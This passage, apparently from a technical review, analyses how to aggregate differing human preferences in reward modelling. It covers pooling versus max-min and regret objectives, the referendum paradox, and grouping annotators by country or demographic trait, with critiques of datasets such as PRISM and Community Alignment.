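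A cap on influence can still lead to a large loss in average utility. In an example from the same paper, 70% of people prefer a response by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount $M$. The first group's choices alone make the response win more than 51% of all comparisons, so pooling chooses it no matter how large $M$ is.

Aouad and colleagues tested how often this matters in a simulated population of "digital twins", AI personas calibrated to real people. The pooled reward disagreed with the population's average reward on 12% of comparisons. Their own method, which follows the majority's choice on each pair more closely, reduced the disagreement to 8%. It would not help in the strong-minority example, where most choices favour B.

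### Whether consistency measures strength

The case for A in that example assumes that the minority's consistency reflects strength of feeling. But consistency can also reflect how carefully people choose, as with the tired annotators earlier. If the minority's choices follow its rewards at least 1.3 times as reliably as the majority's do, its true reward gap is small enough that B gives higher average welfare.

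The 95% could also reflect agreement within the group rather than strength of feeling, because a group reward is a pooled reward for the group's members. The same is true of the first country above, where each person chose only once.

Sampling error is also a problem. Out of 100 annotators, only 15 would belong to the minority. If 34 of the other 85 choose A, average welfare is higher for A when 14 of the 15 choose it and higher for B when 13 do, so one annotator can change the result.

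Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object more generally to using choice frequencies as a measure of importance. Nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled response to the same response with an obvious spelling error, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same reward gap, although the improvement in medical advice matters far more.

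Five annotators stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This suggests that the amounts contain information that choices lack, although the comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

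Payments would help a developer compare prompts, but they don't settle how to compare the amount different people care. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which removes any overall difference in how much people care. Without this step, richer annotators might count for more because they can afford to pay more. Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve only the developer's preferences, so they don't need to make comparisons between people, but a developer who wants to average rewards across groups does.

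### How much group size contributes

Average support across groups can differ from support across annotators, and the difference has a simple formula. Suppose there are $K$ groups with weights $w_g$ and shares $P_g$ choosing A. The average weight is $1/K$. Write $\bar P$ for the unweighted average of the shares, and define the covariance as an average over groups:

$$\operatorname{cov}(w,P)=\frac1K\sum_g\Big(w_g-\frac1K\Big)\big(P_g-\bar P\big)$$

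Multiply by $K$ and expand the product. Since the weights sum to one and the shares sum to $K\bar P$,

$$K\operatorname{cov}(w,P)=\sum_g w_gP_g-\bar P-\bar P+\bar P=\sum_g w_gP_g-\bar P$$

and therefore

$$\underbrace{\sum_g w_gP_g}_{\text{pooled share}}=\underbrace{\bar P}_{\text{mean of group shares}}+\;K\operatorname{cov}(w,P)$$

Economists use the same identity to study productivity. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) describes how Olley and Pakes split an industry's productivity into the unweighted average across firms and a term that is positive when more productive firms have larger market shares. Economists omit the factor $K$ because they define the covariance as a sum instead of an average.

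In the three-country example, the mean of the country shares is 56.7%. The covariance term adds 3.3 points because the largest country is the one that prefers A. Giving every country equal weight removes those 3.3 points but leaves A ahead, so unequal size doesn't explain why pooling selects A when only one of the three countries prefers it.

In the strong-minority example, the mean of the two shares is 67.5% and the covariance term is −19.25 points, so equal weighting reverses the pooled result. A developer can use the identity to check in advance whether rebalancing a dataset could change which of two responses wins. If the groups are the same size, or if size is uncorrelated with support, rebalancing does not change the result.

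The identity also holds for rewards, with $\Delta_g$ in place of $P_g$. In the three-country example, the covariance term contributes 0.174 to the size-weighted average gap of 0.636.

### The referendum paradox

Giving each country equal weight is different from giving each country one vote. If each of the three countries cast one vote for the option most of its annotators chose, B would win two to one, although 60 of the 100 annotators chose A.

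The same thing can happen in any two-tier election, where voters choose within districts and the district results decide the winner. Hannu Nurmi introduced it to social choice theory as the referendum paradox. Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, gives an example with 55 voters in five equal districts. Blue wins two districts by 11 votes to 0 and loses the other three by 5 to 6, so it loses the election despite having 37 of the 55 votes. Blue could have won three districts with the same 37 votes spread differently.

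Real elections have produced such results. In Britain in 1951, Labour won more votes than the Conservatives (48.7% to 48.0%) but fewer seats (295 to 321). Wodak also reports that five of Australia's 45 federal referendums won a national majority but failed because they didn't win in a majority of states.

The paradox doesn't require districts of different sizes. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, state the conditions for three equal districts. Write $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for a candidate's vote shares. The candidate wins the first two districts but loses the overall vote if

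$$x_1>\tfrac12,\qquad x_2>\tfrac12,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3<\tfrac32$$

In the three-country example, B's shares are 60%, 60% and 10%, which average about 43%. B would therefore win the vote by country and lose the overall vote even if the countries were equally large. The paradox arises because a vote by country ignores margins, and B wins two countries narrowly but loses the third heavily.

Feix and colleagues also calculate how often this would happen by chance in large districts. With three districts, the probability is 16.2% if every voter tosses a fair coin, and 12.5% if all possible vote counts in a district are equally likely. Adding districts raises the probability to about 20%, but lowers it when one candidate has a clear overall lead. Annotators don't choose by tossing coins, so these figures only show that the paradox doesn't require an unusual arrangement of votes.

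A developer could produce the paradox in preference training by reducing each country's choices to its majority view before fitting a shared reward. The training data for the three countries would then contain two labels for B and one for A.

Max-min training with B set to zero also chooses B, but for a different reason. It would choose B even if 99 countries preferred A and one preferred B. A vote by country would then choose A. The paradox is therefore a poor objection to max-min training, which isn't meant to follow a majority of any kind.

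Wodak argues that if the majority should rule, it should be the majority of all voters, not a majority of districts. On this view, pooling does better than counting countries when there are two responses. But he leaves open whether the majority should rule at all, which defenders of max-min training dispute.

### When the rules agree

If one response $y^*$ is the best for every group, all the rules choose it. In this case, $r_g(y^*)\ge r_g(y)$ for every group $g$ and response $y$. The logistic function is increasing, so each group is at least as likely to choose $y^*$ over any third response $z$ as to choose $y$ over $z$. Averaging over groups and over $z$ shows that $y^*$ has the highest Borda score, so an unrestricted pooled reward ranks it first.

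Always giving $y^*$ also gives every group the highest reward it can get. No zero point, scale or set of positive weights can make another policy better for the worst-off group or raise the average, and every group's regret is zero. (The rules can still break ties differently, for example if the worst-off group doesn't care which response it gets.)

This rules out the strongest form of Simpson's paradox, in which every group shows one pattern and the combined data show the opposite. If every group prefers A to B, the pooled comparisons between A and B must also favour A.

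Pooling and average welfare can also agree when groups conflict. Aouad and colleagues prove that a majority of choices favours the response with the higher average reward if people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. For a single pair of responses, two groups of equal size satisfy this condition however strong their preferences are. Pooling and average welfare also agree when two groups have equally strong but opposite preferences, because both follow the larger group. With two groups and two responses, they can therefore disagree only if the groups differ in both size and strength of preference.

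This protection no longer holds with more groups or more responses. Suppose three equal groups have reward gaps of 3, −1 and −1. The average gap favours A, but A wins only 49.7% of comparisons. Even with two equal groups, a third response can make the rules disagree. In the earlier three-response example from Shirali and colleagues, $y_2$ has the highest average reward, but pooling ranks $y_1$ above it once $y_3$ makes up more than a small share of the sampled responses.

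### When they diverge

If groups have different favourite responses, the size of the groups, the strength of their preferences and the zero points can each separate the rules:

- **Size** separates size-weighted rules from equally weighted ones. The covariance term has to be larger than the lead it is working against, as in the strong-minority example but not the three-country one.
- **Strength** separates pooling from average welfare, because pooling compresses large reward gaps.
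- **Zero points** separate one version of max-min training from another, and may also separate max-min training from every other rule.

Min-max regret and pooling choose different policies in almost every conflict over two responses. Let $a$ be the largest reward gap in favour of A in any group, and $b$ the largest gap in favour of B. The regret rule gives A with probability $a/(a+b)$, so it always mixes the responses. Pooling without a penalty gives only one of them, except in an exact tie. The regret rule depends only on the group with the largest gap on each side. In the three-country example, adding ten more countries that choose A 40% of the time would leave the regret rule's probability of A at 84%, while pooling would switch to B.

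### What the penalty does

Developers normally do penalize a policy for leaving the reference policy, which brings the results closer together. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often. In the three-country example, the policies then give A this often:

| Objective | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 98% | 60% | 51% |
| Average welfare, size weights | 99.8% | 65% | 52% |
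| Max-min, B set to zero | 2% | 40% | 49% |
| Max-min, rewards centred | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Min-max regret | 84% | 84% | 55% |

With a weak penalty, the policies range from almost always giving B to almost always giving A. With a very strong penalty, they are all close to the reference policy, so the choice of objective hardly matters. Min-max regret doesn't change between the first two columns because, until $\beta$ exceeds about 1.3, raising $p$ reduces the first country's regret faster than it increases the penalty.

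The penalty can also make a reversal look like a small difference. In the strong-minority example, pooling favours B and average welfare favours A. At $\beta=1$, the pooled policy gives A 48% of the time and the average-welfare policy 52%, a difference that a developer could easily mistake for noise. At $\beta=0.1$, the figures are 33% and 73%.

An unbalanced reference policy can hide the difference almost completely. Suppose the reference policy in the three-country example gives A only 1% of the time and $\beta=1$. Pooled training raises A's probability to 1.5%, training on size-weighted average welfare raises it to 1.9%, and min-max regret raises it to 8%, while max-min training with B set to zero lowers it to 0.7%. A developer who sampled 20 responses from either the pooled or the size-weighted policy would usually see no A, even though both objectives rank A above B.

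The exponential lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for pooled training applies only when the policy must stay near the reference policy, so similar outputs don't mean that the penalty has made pooling safe.

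## Grouping annotators by country

Country is often the easiest grouping for a developer to record, and international surveys have already measured values in dozens of countries. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each country.

### Three sets of weights

The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues used 2,539 items from five countries. The table shows each country's weight if a developer weights countries by their share of the items, equally, or by their 2026 populations as listed by the statistics website Worldometer.

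| Country | Items | Weight by data | Equal weight | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 22.5% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Egypt | 570 | 22.4% | 20% | 3.6% |
| India | 376 | 14.8% | 20% | 43.8% |
| China | 309 | 12.2% | 20% | 41.9% |
| Japan | 712 | 28.0% | 20% | 3.6% |

Replacing data weights with equal weights shifts 13 percentage points of influence between countries. Replacing them with population weights shifts 59 points, because the combined share of India and China rises from 27% to 86%.

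Data weights are the hardest of the three to justify here. Each item is a survey question with one country's answers, so Japan has the largest weight because pollsters asked more of the questions there, regardless of how many people answered. Data weights give each inhabitant of Japan about 27 times the influence of an inhabitant of China. Equal weights also treat people unequally, giving each inhabitant of Egypt 12 times the influence of an inhabitant of India.

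Suppose 45% of people in India and China prefer a response, and 60% in the other three countries do. The response wins 56% of comparisons under data weights and 54% under equal weights, but only 47% under population weights. Whether a pooled reward ranks the response higher than its alternative would therefore depend on the weights. Max-min training and min-max regret ignore group weights, so their results would stay the same.

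A developer could also weight countries by their number of users. But people stop using a model that serves them badly, so a country could lose influence because the model had worked poorly there.

### Who gets asked

Much of the work on how preferences for model responses differ by country relies on PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered four of the six conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a detailed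 profile of the participant.

PRISM covers many countries but has few participants from most of them. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each in the United States and Britain to match census data on age, ethnicity and gender. The other 900 or so participants average roughly a dozen per country. All participants were English-speaking online workers.

Model rankings in PRISM vary with where the raters come from. Compared with their overall ranks, Mistral 7B rises seven places among participants from Africa, Llama 7B falls seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 falls four in the United States. These shifts are hard to interpret because even random samples of 100 participants produce quite different rankings.

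A simulation with the American and British samples shows more clearly what happens to people who aren't consulted. Kirk and colleagues drew a small panel at random, chose the model it rated highest on average, and then measured how well that model suited different groups in the population. They repeated this many times for seven kinds of panel. Four were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. The other three had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over.

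Small panels more often picked a model that the population rated poorly. Panels restricted to one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the American data, a panel of 100 men led to lower average welfare across the population than a representative panel of 100 people. A panel of 100 white people led to slightly higher average welfare than the representative panel, but left people who weren't white worse off.

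No panel could have picked a model that was most people's favourite. The best model for the American sample was the favourite of at most 45% of those who saw it alongside up to three others. With four models to choose from, a model would be chosen about 25% of the time by chance.

### Disagreement within countries

Zhang and colleagues addressed the small samples per country with a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language (or English, in India) and chose one of four responses to each. Three responses were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was a default reply from a Llama model.

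Most of the prompts concerned two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. A participant scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for each choice, and Zhang and colleagues averaged these into one score per scale. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two scales.

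Some of that spread must be noise. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each person's score on each scale is based on about seven choices. People who picked among the three written responses at random would mostly score between 0.2 and 0.8, and their scores would also fall in all four quadrants.

When the 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a tilt that noise can't explain. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people had scores at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both scales. This figure measures overlap in values, not how many people liked the answers. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

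### Why similar responses hide group differences

A model with such uniform answers is a poor source of comparisons for learning what countries want. Suppose that countries share most preferences but differ in how much they value one trait, such as religious language. Write $t(y)$ for how much of the trait a response has, and let country $g$'s reward be

$$r_g(y)=r_0(y)+\theta_g\,t(y)$$

where $r_0$ is the part that everyone shares. If two responses differ in the trait by $d$ and in total reward by $\Delta$, one comparison carries this much statistical information about $\theta_g$:

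$$I=\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,d^2$$

When $d=0$, the information is zero and people in every country choose alike. If $d$ shrinks by a factor of ten, a developer needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same precision. The fitted group rewards will then look similar, and max-min training may select the same policy as pooling, which the developer could easily mistake for agreement between countries.

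As noted earlier, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a traditional response. If every sample is equally likely to be traditional, that probability is about 4%, and about 8% of random pairs would contrast a traditional response with another kind. If China's 309 items in the five-country experiment were random pairs of this kind, only about 24 would be informative.

Making the model's output more random doesn't reliably help, because responses can differ in wording without differing in values. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values works better, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, since each response makes others of the same kind less likely. It also raised the share of sets that included a response emphasizing security, from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named no particular values.

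They then tested whether contrasting responses made values easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they compared repeated samples from one Llama model, the original replies from 21 models, and contrasting responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always favoured one end of one scale. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples, even those from 21 models, expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on contrasting responses did so about 70–90% of the time.

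GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a shared bias could inflate the win rates. But it did both for all three sources, so the difference between them is credible. Real annotators are less consistent than the simulated one, so learning their preferences would take more data.

A developer who adopts contrasting samples to learn group rewards may also change the pooled ranking, since Borda scores depend on the sampled alternatives.

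Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A developer can therefore compare preferences across countries on the same responses, which is rarely possible with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

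### How much a country label captures

To judge whether countries make useful groups, we would like to know how much of the variation in preferences lies between them. For a single pair of responses, the variance of people's choices splits exactly into two parts:

$$P(1-P)=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g P_g(1-P_g)}_{\text{within countries}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(P_g-P)^2}_{\text{between countries}}$$

In the earlier three-country example, where 90%, 40% and 40% chose A, the total variance is 0.24 and the variance between countries is 0.06. So even in this example, three quarters of the variance lies within countries. The within-country part also includes people's inconsistency from one choice to the next, and separating this from lasting disagreement requires repeated choices.

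In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified the right country 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. Neither this kind of test nor wide disagreement within countries, like that in the YouGov survey, shows how much of the variation in answers is within countries and how much is between them.

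This is good evidence that national differences exist, but they could still be small on any one question. If two countries' average answers differed by 0.4 standard deviations on each of 40 unrelated questions, a classifier that combined all 40 would be right 90% of the time, yet differences between the countries would account for less than 4% of the variance on each question. A group reward has to predict individual choices, so the variance explained on each question matters more than the classifier's accuracy.

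Preference datasets may contain even less of this signal than surveys do. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model with a shared part and an adjustment for each person. On Community Alignment, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points. On PRISM, a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than a random other person's did.

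The method Eldagla and colleagues used could detect strong differences. When they added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could have missed preferences that were weaker or took another form.

The result is weaker evidence against grouping annotators by country than it appears. For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used only English comparisons from 200 people, which removes most of the variation between the five countries. PRISM has more countries, but the median person supplied only 15 of the test comparisons. A country's average preferences can be measurable even when each individual's are not. Still, if national differences were large in PRISM, the personal adjustments should have picked up some of them.

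### Reward models for single countries

A more direct test is to train a reward model on one country's comparisons and see whether it predicts that country's choices better. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues did this with PRISM data from seven countries. They left out the United States and Britain, which they treat as the majority, and countries with 20 or fewer participants. Within each country they put 85% of people in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no one's choices appeared in both.

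Two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3, served as global baselines without further training. For each model, the country baseline was that model fine-tuned on all of one country's comparisons.

Their own method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), changes which comparisons count. It can first drop pairs where the global model already agrees clearly with the annotator. It then multiplies the loss on each remaining pair by

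$$W=\min\Big\{1,\;e^{(r_0(y_w)-r_0(y_l))/T}\Big\}$$

where $r_0$ is here the global model's reward and $T$ sets how sharply the weight falls. A pair has full weight if the global model agrees with the annotator, and less weight the more strongly it disagrees.

The table shows the percentage of test comparisons that each model ordered correctly. The SCPO columns use filtering and weighting with tuned settings for OpenAssistant, and weighting alone for Tülu 3, where it worked best on average.

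| Country | OpenAssistant, global | Country baseline | SCPO | Tülu 3, global | Country baseline | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.8 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
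| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning on a country's own data raised average accuracy by 3.6 points for the small model but only 0.3 for Tülu 3, whose accuracy fell in South Africa, Australia and Israel. The global Tülu 3 model also did slightly better on average than the small model after country fine-tuning. Much of the small model's gain may therefore be general skill at judging responses.

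The experiment also lacks the most important comparison here, a baseline reward model fine-tuned on all seven countries together. Nor do Oh and colleagues report how well a model trained on one country predicts choices in another. Fine-tuning on PRISM data from any country might teach a model about PRISM's short replies and contentious topics, so even the small model's gains don't show that the country label helped.

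The error bars don't help much because they leave out the uncertainty from small test sets. They reflect retraining with different random seeds, which changed the country baselines by no more than about 1.5 points. Mexico's test set seems to have 122 comparisons, since its single-run accuracies are all multiples of 1/122. That gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, or more once we allow for several comparisons coming from the same person.

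Another test by Oh and colleagues shows how much countries have in common. When they trained the small model only on the pairs that remained after filtering, without weights, its average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The model had learned to reverse the global model's judgements, including many that people in the country shared.

The differences that remain after filtering aren't necessarily cultural either. Oh and colleagues list an answer about slicing a cheesecake that breaks off into computer code among the most divergent responses. This is a good reason to give large disagreements less weight, but doing so also reduces the influence of a country's most distinctive preferences. Suppose people in one country choose the spiritual reply to the grieving user, and the global model prefers the secular one by 2. With $T=1$, those choices get only 14% of the usual weight, even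 though these are the people a max-min developer would worry about.

On GlobalOpinionQA, SCPO's rewards matched the distribution of a country's survey answers more closely on average than the global model's did (89.7% similarity against 83.0%), but the similarity didn't improve for Australia. Oh and colleagues ran this test only for Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which they selected because SCPO had done well there on PRISM.

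### Can reward models judge cultural content?

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often ask a model to stand in for a country's annotators or to judge the finished policy. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. Each prompt has one suitable response and three unsuitable ones. The best model, Qwen3-235B, picked the suitable response 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Models did best on safety and worst on values, where their accuracy also varied most between cultures.

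Some of the benchmark's responses were also edited to see which changes affected the scores. The stronger models' scores changed most when the cultural content was changed. The weaker models' scores changed more when a response was rephrased, put into another language, or stripped of an explicit cultural label. A policy trained on a weak model's scores could learn to mention a country often without including cultural content that its people would recognize.

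CARB equates each culture with a language, so "Spanish" and "Arabic" each cover many countries. It also assumes one suitable answer per culture, even for questions about values. This makes it a reasonable test of cultural knowledge but a poor test of whether a model can represent people who disagree with others in their country.

Models also tend to underestimate differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four language models' estimates with survey results on 150 everyday scenarios. The spread between societies in GPT-5's estimates was on average 49% of the spread in the survey.

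If countries' preferences between responses move closer together in the same way, simulated annotators could hide a conflict completely. Suppose 75% of people in one country and 45% in another prefer the first of two responses. Halving each figure's distance from their average gives 67.5% and 52.5%, so majorities in both countries appear to prefer the first response. Every objective would then choose it, although most people in the second country prefer the other.

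### The case for and against country groups

The best evidence for grouping annotators by country comes from training on values rather than general chatbot preferences. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons. They then trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B policy with DPO for each of five countries and scored the policies against a different survey, which covers managers in 62 societies. Training on a country's own data brought a policy's answers closer to that country's scores, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives.

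Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the country-trained answers more typical of their country's values. However, Agarwal and colleagues had picked the prompts where the two models' scores differed most, which makes any difference easier to see. They also asked what was typical of the country rather than which answer the evaluators wanted, and someone could recognize a reply as typically Brazilian but still dislike it.

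Grouping annotators by country also has practical advantages. A developer can often tell which country a user is in without asking about religion or politics, and a group-conditioned policy could use that information directly. Developers can use national surveys to check whether the annotators resemble the population.

Oh and colleagues warn that their English data may not reflect what people want in Spanish in Chile and Mexico, or in Hebrew in Israel. In many countries, English speakers who do paid online work are not typical of the population. Collecting comparisons in local languages solves this problem, but a model may write worse Hindi than French. Annotators in India and France would then be choosing among responses of different quality, and the developer could mistake the result for a difference in values. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by generating everything in English, but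 this meant they did not test the languages people actually use.

The most serious objection is that a max-min objective uses only each group's average, so it can overlook minorities within countries. A minority of 15% in India would have about 220 million members, nearly twice the population of Egypt. Egypt would count as a group, but this minority would get no separate protection, even if its members strongly disliked every answer the model gave them. Raising India's weight could make things worse for them, because the extra weight would go to the average Indian preference.

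## Grouping annotators by demographic trait or by inferred preference

A country's average preference can hide the preferences of a minority of millions, so a developer may want to divide annotators into smaller groups, based either on traits such as age, gender, race and politics or on the choices they make. Groups based on traits are easier to explain, but recent evidence suggests that they predict people's judgements rather poorly.

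### Training on separate demographic groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much annotators' traits matter in training, using 27,375 ratings collected from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and scored each one from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so raters saw a lot of objectionable text.

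Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but the body reports that figure for sensitivity. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself.

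Two groups can differ in their average ratings and still prefer the same responses, for example if one group rates every response a point higher. The training experiments are better evidence of whether preferences differ. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers. The table compares the effect of changing the annotators with the effects of three technical choices.

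| What changed | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Liberal or conservative raters | 0.049 (emotional awareness) |
| Race | White or Black raters | 0.046 (emotional awareness) |
| Gender | Female or male raters | 0.035 (toxicity) |
| Rating scale | Five-point or binary | 0.044 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 (toxicity) |
| Algorithm | DPO or Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.139 (toxicity) |

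Models trained on feedback from liberal annotators and from White annotators scored higher on emotional awareness, and models trained on women's feedback were less toxic. Ali and colleagues describe the effects of technical choices as even stronger, but that is true only of how disagreement was handled and which algorithm was used. The rating scale made about as much difference as the choice of group. Its effect looks larger in the paper's abstract because the 22% reported there is relative to the binary scale's effect, while the introduction gives the group differences in percentage points.

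The result on disagreement is the most relevant to pooling. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each response by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only the first person's rating by 0.146. Averaging and keeping the first rating both leave one label per response, so the number of labels can't explain the gap between them. Averaging also ignores who gave which rating, so most of the benefit of preserving disagreement didn't require group labels.

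The group comparisons are also extreme, since they replace all of one group's ratings with another's. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising women's share of the data from 50% to 60% would lower toxicity by only about 0.004. So for these two qualities, a developer would gain more from choosing a good algorithm and keeping minority ratings than from adjusting the demographic mix.

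That doesn't show how much grouping matters to the groups themselves. A better algorithm may help everyone, while a change of annotators may help some people at others' expense. GPT-4o mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness, and nobody asked conservative or Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings. A low score could mean a worse model, or one that suits people with a different idea of emotional awareness.

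### Do people who share a trait share preferences?

Ali and colleagues also measured how much members of each group agreed on toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A reward fitted to any of these groups would average over much disagreement.

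A much larger study found clearer differences in which chatbots people like. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at once and pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The figure was 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. (The authors work at Prolific, a company that recruits participants for such studies.)

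Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. But noise should affect the political and ethnic groups too, so it probably doesn't explain why age stands out. In the study by Ali and colleagues, however, age had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. The trait that matters seems to change with the question, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use the same groups for every prompt.

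Even a strong trait effect may explain little of the overall variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed judgements of whether tweets were sexist. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, while annotators' traits and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. Yet Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist. That raises the probability of a sexist label from 50% to 85% for a borderline tweet, but only from 1% to about 5% for a tweet that almost nobody finds sexist. A dataset full of clear cases will therefore make traits look unimportant, even if they matter a lot for contested ones.

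Predicting the judgements of annotators who are not in the training data is a harder test for trait groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They gave the model either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator.

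When the test included annotators from the training data, demographic traits improved predictions somewhat, and annotators' identification numbers improved them far more. Adding traits to the identification numbers gave no substantial further gain. For new annotators, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone, because the improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. Their traits worked as an identification number, so the model learned about one person instead of a group.

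These ratings measure how people perceive a text, not which of two answers they prefer. But the model had the same architecture as many reward models, and a developer who adds annotator traits to a reward model could make the same mistake. A test on new comparisons from annotators in the training data would show an improvement that does not carry over to other people.

Earlier studies also found that demographic traits explain little. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), Alipour, Sen and colleagues modelled when language models agreed with individual annotators about offensive text. Their statistical model had a pseudo-$R^2$, a rough measure of explanatory power, of 0.015 when it used gender, ethnicity and the dataset, and 0.213 when they added features of the text and of the individual's judgements. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations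 represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), Brown, Atreja and colleagues found that disagreement over the text predicted agreement between model and annotator far better than traits did. They cite a 2024 estimate that personal descriptions account for less than 10% of the variance in annotations.

### Describing a group to a model

If a reward model could already predict each group's preferences, a developer could name the group in the prompt instead of collecting comparisons from its members. In tests run mostly in 2024, Yang (2025, *Reward Model Perspectives*) examined this with seven open reward models. The models scored every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys. Yang turned the scores into probabilities and compared them with each group's answers.

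How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. The models were more consistent in how they ranked the groups from best to worst matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They best matched Southerners and people with less formal education. Yang tried three ways of telling the models which group to represent: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member, and a survey question with the member's reply. None reliably brought the scores closer to that group's answers, and most models did better without them.

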